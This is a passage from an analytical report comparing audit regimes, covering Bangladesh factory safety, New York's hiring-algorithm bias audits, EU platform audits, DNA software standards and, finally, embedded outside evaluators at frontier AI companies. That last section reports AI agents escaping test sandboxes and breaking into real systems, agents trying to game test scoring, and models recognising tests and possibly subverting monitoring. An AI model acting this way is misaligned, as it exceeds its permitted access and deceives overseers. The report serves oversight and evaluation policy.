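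These repair records don't show how many lives the programme has saved. Deaths are a poor measure of its effect because one event, the Rana Plaza collapse, accounted for about 90% of the deaths counted at exporting factories in 2012 and 2013. The toll would almost certainly have fallen in later years even without repairs.

### The Alliance and a randomised trial

According to Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), several American retailers refused to join the Accord because unions were parties to it and could take brands to binding arbitration. Walmart, Target, Gap and 26 other companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The Alliance covered 600 to 700 factories with about 1.2 million workers. Over five and a half years it suspended 179 factories, which barred them from supplying any member.

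The Alliance could therefore punish a factory about as severely as the Accord could. It was weaker at holding brands to account, because no union could force a member to pay for repairs or to stop buying from a dangerous supplier. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and 22 of its 29 members joined a successor, Nirapon. Factories were not randomly assigned to the two schemes, so comparing their repair rates would not isolate the effect of arbitration.

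The best experimental evidence comes from the Alliance. Bangladesh made safety committees compulsory in 2013 for factories with at least 50 workers, but few complied. Boudreau, an economist, worked with the Alliance to enforce the law at 41 randomly chosen factories while 43 others waited their turn. All 84 already had a committee, at least on paper. At each of the 41, the Alliance trained four committee members for two days and approved a plan of meetings and risk assessments. For six months, the committee had to email evidence of each activity within two or three days. The Alliance followed up with calls and visits, some unannounced, and a factory that repeatedly sent nothing risked suspension.

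Boudreau's own team visited every factory three times over nine to ten months in 2017 and 2018, interviewing randomly selected workers and checking the production floor against a list of 26 safety items. After three or four months of the programme, compliance with the committee law was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the first group, and an index of safety conditions and awareness was 0.16 standard deviations higher. Among the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by about 15%. Boudreau found no sign that factories had cut wages or jobs to pay for the changes, or that productivity had fallen much.

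Recorded injuries rose slightly, mainly because workers reported more minor ones. An auditor who used the injury register to measure safety would have marked these factories down for more complete reporting. The number of complaints to the Accord is similarly ambiguous, since it could rise when conditions get worse or when workers feel safer complaining.

The gains were modest and uneven. Better-managed factories improved most, while badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. By the last visit, the committees were still more active than those in the waiting factories, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. The waiting factories were also in the Alliance's building safety programme, so the trial measured only what active committees added to that programme. The Alliance helped to fund the study, although no sponsor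 could review or veto it before it circulated.

No comparable experiment has tested the Accord, but Boudreau describes research on parts of its design. Amengual and Distelhorst's study of Gap's suppliers found that a failing audit grade improved compliance when it came with a threat of fewer orders. This finding supports making repairs a condition of doing business.

### Who pays, who controls and what is left out

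Factory owners can object that the brands impose the standards while the factories pay for the sprinklers. The Accord required brands to make repairs affordable but let them choose how. The $2 million settlement, divided among 150 factories, comes to about $13,000 each. Some suppliers received much more. In the International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh*, one says the Accord paid 75% of the cost of its fire protection system and arranged an interest-free loan from a buyer for the rest. The scheme chose this testimonial, though, and it does not show what the average factory received.

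It is also unclear how the costs affect workers. Boudreau's finding about wages is only partly relevant, because a committee meeting costs far less than a structural repair. She cites a study of Costa Rica, which found that multinationals' enforcement of labour standards reduced suppliers' sales and employment but raised their workers' earnings, and benefited the country on balance. This offers some reassurance for Bangladesh, but a worker whose factory closes would still need another job. The Accord's 2013 text required brands only to make reasonable efforts to find dismissed workers jobs with safe suppliers.

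Another complaint was that foreign companies and unions were doing the work of a sovereign government. Factory owners had not signed the Accord and had seats only on its advisory board. The Accord's defenders could point to the government's record, such as the more than two years it took to issue rules for the safety committees. Just Style reported that a later deal with the factory owners' association gave the Accord 281 days to wind down its local operations. The RMG Sustainability Council took over the Accord's staff and functions on 1 June 2020.

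Factory owners now share control of the council with brands and unions. This largely addresses the complaint about foreign control but gives the inspected industry a say in running the inspectorate. The brands' legal obligations remain in a separate agreement with the unions. The inspection reports also remain public, so outsiders might notice if the engineers became lenient, for instance from a sudden drop in new hazards reported per visit.

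The programme is also narrow, covering only fire, electrical, structural and boiler safety, so a factory can pass every inspection and still pay very little. Bangladesh's garment workers won a 36% rise in the minimum wage in November 2026 through a government wage board, after weeks of protests, according to the Khaleej Times' *Bangladesh garment workers win 36% wage rise after weeks of protests* (2026). The Accord planned to accept complaints about wages and contracts from late 2025, but put the expansion on hold in February 2026. One defence of the narrow scope is that a second engineer can check the strength of a column more easily than a second auditor can check whether workers feel free to join a union.

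Many factories are outside the programme. On 30 September 2026 the Bangladesh programme covered 1,766 factories, 2.8 million workers and 248 brands, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The factory owners' association alone represents around 4,000 factories. In 2025, a fire in Dhaka's Mirpur district killed at least 16 people. Exits were locked, and as far as the Accord knew, no member brand had listed the site where the fire started.

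The Accord has also run a programme in Pakistan since 2023. It covered 457 factories by the end of September 2026. In both countries the obligations bind only brands that choose to sign. Hugo Boss, a founding member of the Pakistan programme, declined to renew in January 2026 and said its own audits would continue. Campaigners then drew attention to inspection findings at eight factories linked to the company, including blocked emergency exits. The company agreed in October to return from January 2027, according to TexTalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026). The Pakistan programme renews automatically until the end of 2029. The Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026, and in April the brands and unions were still preparing to negotiate its renewal.

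## Algorithm audits in New York City and under the EU's Digital Services Act

New York City has no public list of the employers covered by its law on automated hiring tools. Each employer decides whether the law applies to it, and outsiders usually can't check the decision. The Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, published a list of the factories it covered, so workers could notice if theirs was missing. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission names the online platforms that need an annual audit, but each platform chooses its own auditor. In both places, a company can follow the wording of the rule while the public learns little of what the rule was supposed to reveal.

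### Who has to audit a hiring tool

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It took effect in July 2023 and applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Under the law and the rules that implement it, an independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

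The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose two employers lease the same software for scoring CVs. The first gives the score a weight of 40%, a manager's opinion 30% and a written test 30%. The law applies because the score outweighs every other criterion. The second gives the score 40%, the manager's opinion 40% and the test 20%. The score only equals the manager's opinion in weight, so the second employer needs no audit, although the software may mark down the same people. Neither employer has to explain its reasoning to the city, and the vendor that built the software has no duties under the law.

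### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate an *impact ratio* for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The table shows four of the seven racial and ethnic groups in an example from the city's rules.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
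|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

Federal regulators use a rule of thumb, the *four-fifths rule*, to treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

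In the city's example, the auditor also leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the white selection rate stayed the same, the ratio for Black applicants would fall below 0.8. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 public audits they could find up to November 2024. They concluded that once missing data is taken into account, the tools could often breach the four-fifths rule.

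One selection can change a small group's ratio considerably. In the city's example, the only combined group with a ratio below 0.8 is Native American women. The tool selected 7 of 17, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, though the auditor must still publish the group's selection rate. Omitting these ratios is statistically sensible, but the same small groups may be left out every year.

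An employer can also rely on an audit that pools its data with other employers'. Suppose ten employers of equal size use a tool. Nine select 50% of men and 50% of women, while the tenth selects 50% of men and 30% of women. The tenth employer's own ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.6, but it can post the pooled figure of 0.96.

For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. But if an employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, that group might include 16 men and 4 women, a ratio of 0.25.

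### What 391 employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices in October and November 2023. They searched as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

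The roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer may use no automated tool, have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the audit where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*: outsiders find no evidence of compliance but can't call it non-compliance, because they don't know whether the law applies. The term describes what outsiders know, since each employer either is or isn't complying. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Another employer had posted an audit with a disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

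The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emailed to applicants.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been fair, but selective posting could also explain this result. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many tools on the market, if not most, violate the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. As a hypothetical example, if half of all audited tools had a ratio below 0.8, and employers published 90% of the good results and 5% of the bad ones, about 95% of the published results would be good.

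Wright and colleagues say their data can't prove that this happened, but employers had a motive. The researchers put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, based on $1,500 a day. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a low ratio on the employer's own website would help the plaintiff.

### The Comptroller checks the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law during its first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received very few. The Comptroller's staff therefore made test calls to 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State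 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working phone line would probably bring in few complaints, because an applicant who received no notice may not know that software was involved.

The state Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies with published audits that the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, including possible problems with data and auditors' independence. The department has not fully investigated these, so they remain unconfirmed. Both reviews covered only companies known to have published an audit, so they could not show how many others should have published one.

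The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. The first claim is weak because the department had rarely looked for violations beyond the complaints it received. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had that power.

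### X replaces its auditor

Null compliance is much less of a problem under the Digital Services Act (DSA), because the Commission's list of designated very large platforms and search engines is public. Article 37 requires each of them to have an independent audit every year. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform then publishes a report on how it will respond to the recommendations. The Commission can use the audits as background, but it bases fines on its own investigation.

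Articles 34 and 35 contain the hardest obligations to audit. They require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to fundamental rights or public health. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the first 19 audit reports and found that auditors had mostly checked procedures. For example, platforms must assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this but avoided saying that a particular launch had needed an assessment, partly because nobody had yet settled what a good assessment looks like.

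FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, was the only auditor to give negative opinions on these obligations. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation affected the risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not produce it. X had a policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI also criticised X for treating this policy purely as a safeguard, when it might create risks as well.

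X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these obligations. It argued that the law was unclear and that the Commission, which had been investigating X since December 2023, might disagree with FTI. For the second round of audits, published in November 2025, X hired BDO instead. BDO gave no opinion on obligations that the Commission was investigating.

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Four other platforms, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, had received similar disclaimers in the first round. The coalition reasons that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. But an auditor can give an opinion on the evidence it has and state what is missing, as FTI did. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Under the *Schmitt*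 ruling on breast implants, evidence of a problem obliged a certifier to do more, whereas the coalition's guidance leads an auditor to say less when officials suspect a problem.

This doesn't prove that X changed auditors to avoid criticism. The DSA doesn't require a platform to keep the same auditor, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. But BDO belonged to the coalition, so X could have predicted that BDO would withhold those opinions. Polluting plants in Gujarat could also drop an auditor who reported violations, until the trial removed that freedom.

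On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the DSA's transparency obligations. It had not yet decided whether X had broken the rules on systemic risk, so the fine neither confirms nor refutes FTI's negative opinions on X's compliance with those rules. The investigation had taken two years. If auditors stay silent during investigations and any appeals, the public could wait much longer for an independent opinion on the obligations most in doubt.

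### A DNA software standard that asked too little

Even an auditor willing to give an opinion may apply a standard that requires very little. American crime laboratories use *probabilistic genotyping software* to interpret DNA samples that may contain material from several people. The software calculates how much more probable the DNA results are if a suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. An analyst must first estimate how many people contributed.

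Each laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats the tests as audits and compares the standard with reports from five of them. On a lenient reading, all five complied, but they fell short of what its drafters appeared to want.

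The standard requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and, in a separate clause, to evaluate the information that users enter. Two of the audits tested the software using the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case doesn't know. In a third audit, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software wrongly excluded some true contributors as a result. A laboratory could therefore satisfy both clauses by measuring accuracy only with correct inputs and studying incorrect inputs without measuring accuracy. It would not learn how often the software fails when the analyst makes a mistake.

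The standard was also meant to make laboratories set limits on the kinds of sample the software could be trusted with. None of the five audits set such limits, because no clause required them. The limits matter in court, where judges have excluded results from samples outside the range that a laboratory had tested. One report described false negative rates of up to 16% as performance "as expected", but it had never stated what rate it expected, so no rate could have counted as a failure.

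Jin and colleagues deliberately chose the most lenient reading of the standard, so the study shows what the standard permits, and stricter assessors might read it differently. They had only five reports out of perhaps a hundred, all on the same software. Three of the audits were older than the standard, and only one claimed to follow it. But if the older audits could comply without changes, the standard required little that was new from laboratories. At least one federal court has nevertheless treated compliance with such standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

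*Audit washing* is the use of an audit to lend credibility to a system that is inadequate or that the audit has not properly tested. It can happen even when the auditor is honest and everyone follows the rules. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news reports that New York's law made companies prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias. A job applicant who believed this could be falsely reassured by an audit whose numbers were all correct.

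### Narrower discretion, access and independent tests

New York could reduce null compliance by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to file a short declaration, with reasons if it thinks the tool is exempt. Employers that now publish nothing would then have to make a claim that somebody could check, for example against vendors' customer lists. The genotyping standard could replace "address accuracy" with "state the acceptable error rate before testing". Jin and colleagues suggest requiring the steps that matter while letting laboratories choose the threshold, which answers much of the usual objection that precise rules stop good auditors from adapting to unusual cases.

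Better access would help auditors explain a bad result. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's model or training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An auditor who could run the tool might add an employment gap to a CV and see how far the score fell, whereas an impact ratio doesn't identify the cause. Access would not have solved the problem at X, where FTI saw enough to give negative opinions but X was free to replace it. Having an outside body appoint the auditor would have been more useful there.

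Regulators can also run tests themselves. New York's consumer department has promised to use demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. If the employer picks the CVs, the demonstration will be another staged display, so the department should supply its own. It could also send employers fictitious CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If a tool advanced 50% of one set and 40% of the other, the department would need about 390 CVs in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is a lot of work to test one employer, but reasonable to test a vendor whose tool many employers share. The test would detect only bias triggered by names, so the department would still need data on real applicants.

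New York should probably start with the declarations. They require few resources, and the department can't choose which tools to test until it knows who uses them.

### The case for modest first rules

By late 2024, Local Law 144 had made 116 audits public, and researchers found many of the law's faults by reading them. The law also created a market for auditors and gave them practice. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs in order to comply. A strict pass mark in 2023 might have made matters worse, because a single decision about one applicant can move a small group's ratio by more than 0.1, and employers would have had a stronger reason to choose flattering data. Albert accepts that the DSA audits give some basic visibility into how platforms try to comply, but he rates their current value for systemic risks as very low.

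This defence works only if the first rule produces the information needed to write a better one. Local Law 144 doesn't produce enough, because researchers don't know who uses the tools and so can't tell whether discrimination has risen or fallen since the law took effect. Collecting this information should be easier under audit laws for frontier AI, because they apply to only a few companies.

Other states have taken different approaches, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut borrowed from New York's framework but dropped the bias audit. From October 2027, employers must tell candidates about the tool, its purpose and the data it uses. Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test. Connecticut's approach avoids the false assurance of a weak audit, but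 the public gets no selection rates. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. This sets the minimum standard that New York's law lacks, although someone still has to detect the effect.

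## Safety pledges and outside evaluators at AI companies in 2026

Only a handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, so they are easy to identify, whereas New York's officials don't know which employers use hiring software. It is harder for outsiders to see what happens inside these *frontier AI developers*. Until recently, an outside tester usually received a finished model shortly before its release, and the company decided what else to show. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to that of an employee. Both companies still choose the evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators may see and publish.

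### The summer's incidents and September's pledges

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the agents as trying to cheat on the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and entered the systems of three real organisations.

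Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests fall short. A model can do damage inside the company long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And some models can tell when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's cars could. Apollo had an interest in the outcome because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incidents supports its argument.

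On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Six days later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

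### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and *alignment* (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use. The risks to watch for include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models hacking into systems by unintended routes.
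2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and listed companies have similar layers, but they also have regulators. The accord is voluntary. It sets no penalty, assigns no federal agency to supervise it and names no auditors. It also leaves open what qualifications an auditor needs, what counts as independence, which tests to run and whether anyone has to publish the results. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an audit firm points out that two developers could keep the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. Her firm sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from formal standards, but the accord's text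 supports her point.

The unions in Bangladesh could take companies to arbitration, but nobody can do that to a company that breaks the White House accord. A developer can sign the accord whether it plans to hire a demanding auditor or a lenient one, so its signature is weak evidence of its intentions. The accord may still have had some effect. OpenAI cited it in November when announcing its own assessors, and the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

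### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work inside the company and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

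| Evaluator | Task and access | Staff, money and other ties | Publication | Talking to employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Tests of models and safeguards, alignment assessments; access limited at first | Anthropic pays; the two companies also run a joint business group | Limited rights at first | Planned |
| METR, at Anthropic | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, with some exclusions | Six people; METR takes no payment | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
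| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval | Unclear |
| METR, at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring to follow | METR takes no payment | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models subvert safeguards | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions | Approved staff; limits on using what they say |
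| Transluce, at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public | Unclear |

The METR team at Anthropic has the broadest access in the table. Its six members have company hardware and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

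OpenAI has given its assessors deep access to a few things. METR, for example, can query *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, from the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can also read records of what the model did and what the monitoring software flagged. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation lists the four questions it will investigate:

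- whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their safeguards
- whether tests can provoke them to do so
- whether they have done it during OpenAI's internal use
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

The incidents of the summer show why these questions matter. But an assessor who works through a list of agreed claims is unlikely to find a problem that nobody thought to include. Apollo's access also covers only specific models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A company that knows which training run an outsider will examine can take more care over that run than over others.

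### Approved colleagues and no Slack

Employees learn much of what they know from other employees. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk to staff whom the company has approved in advance, and it can suggest others. If someone who is not on the list approaches Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She added that none of them could read the company's messages on Slack.

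Suppose ten people in a company of 1,000 know that the monitoring software has been missing some of the agents' actions (the figures are invented). An evaluator who interviews 30 employees at random has about a 26% chance of reaching at least one of them, and one who interviews 100 has about a 65% chance. If the company picks the interviewees, it can reduce the chance to zero by leaving those ten out, without telling anyone to lie. It might do this by accident, since a manager asked for knowledgeable and articulate colleagues may not think of the engineer who has been complaining.

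One of the ten might also come forward. A garment worker in Bangladesh can complain confidentially to the safety inspector, but an OpenAI employee who wants to raise a concern with Apollo can expect the company to learn of the conversation beforehand. Even if OpenAI never punished anyone for this, some employees would probably not risk it.

A separate rule bars Apollo from publishing information from an employee discussion unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes the finding independently. The rule has some justification, because people misremember things and would soon stop talking to an evaluator that published office gossip. But relying on attestation is the opposite of external confirmation, because the company being audited confirms the evidence against itself. Apollo can reduce this problem by stating publicly that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explaining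 how this limits its conclusions. Readers can then look more closely at any subject on which OpenAI has declined several times.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House accord but not Altman's much stronger pledge, and takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from that pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

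OpenAI replied to the critics that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

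The critics are right that the access falls short of the pledge, at least in this first phase. The pledge was for access like an employee's, and few employees need clearance to talk to a colleague. Some of the assessors will probably still see technical material that many OpenAI employees never do. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to the full commitment, and nothing OpenAI has published rules that out.

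The terms on which outside evaluators can publish their findings have improved over the year. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. During a pilot in July and August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, agreed that OpenAI could redact their public summary and that they would not disclose the redactions independently. Under Apollo's November terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

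### Why the companies hold things back

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything itself because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. It proposes instead that embedded evaluators see the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Its two reasons for not publishing everything explain the redactions better than they explain why evaluators can't see some information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

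The fear of leaks has some basis. METR works with several competing developers, and in August it disclosed two notable security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for access to public AI models. METR's six-person team at Anthropic is separated even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. If that separation holds, it weakens the argument for keeping the architecture secret from the team.

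Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, gave another reason for the redactions. He wrote that describing exactly what is speeding up the company's research would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is plausible but also convenient for a company, and outsiders can't tell from a blacked-out paragraph whether safety or convenience was the stronger motive, though someone who has read the paragraph could tell them. METR's right to challenge Anthropic's redactions in public therefore matters more than the length of the list of permitted redactions.

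The companies offered these terms after prompting from others. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had published its own proposal, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

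### Six people in a large company

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike Anthropic, a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave. The teams also differ in size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

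He is right about some kinds of problem. Suppose the company produces 2,000 relevant documents a week and the six evaluators read 50 each, or 300 in total (these figures are also invented). If they choose documents at random and one in a hundred shows a certain failure, they have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one example. A small team can therefore find routine failures. But a failure that appears in only one document has a 15% chance of being in the sample, and the summer's incidents were closer to this kind. The calculation also assumes that the evaluators can draw from all the documents, recognise what they find, and spend the whole week reading.

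More evaluators would help find rare failures. Tips from employees would also help, which is another reason to worry about the rules on conversations. Krell suggests that Anthropic add evaluators as its models become more capable and that readers treat the findings of a six-person team as pilot results.

### Who chooses the evaluators and what else they sell

In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture would have trouble meeting that standard because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two announced a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic will also fund Accenture's evaluation work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That could pay for far more staff than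 any nonprofit can afford, but a consulting company that helps businesses adopt AI models could lose business by reporting that one of them is unsafe.

Anthropic says an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it assesses and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic and its directly funded contract fit poorly with that standard. Anthropic could answer that Accenture is too large for any single client to matter much to it, but Anthropic may matter more to the partners who run the joint business.

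METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. METR relies on donations, but developers give it access to their models and free *tokens* (the units in which companies sell the use of a model), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing this support would not bankrupt METR, but it would make much of its work impossible. AI developers also still choose their assessors, unlike the plants under Gujarat's new rules.

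Goodfire is harder to judge. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. Mowshowitz treats that as evidence of its motives but still thinks the arrangement looks like contract work, since Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Such work can make a model safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit, and counting it as one of four independent assessments makes the programme look somewhat larger than it is.

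### What evaluators have found so far

Most of the findings published by November came from reviews that began before the September pledges. These findings are the best available evidence of what the evaluators will say when they find problems.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. It gave METR some non-public material to review the claim. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim. The review did not find that the risk was high, but a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would not have made this criticism.

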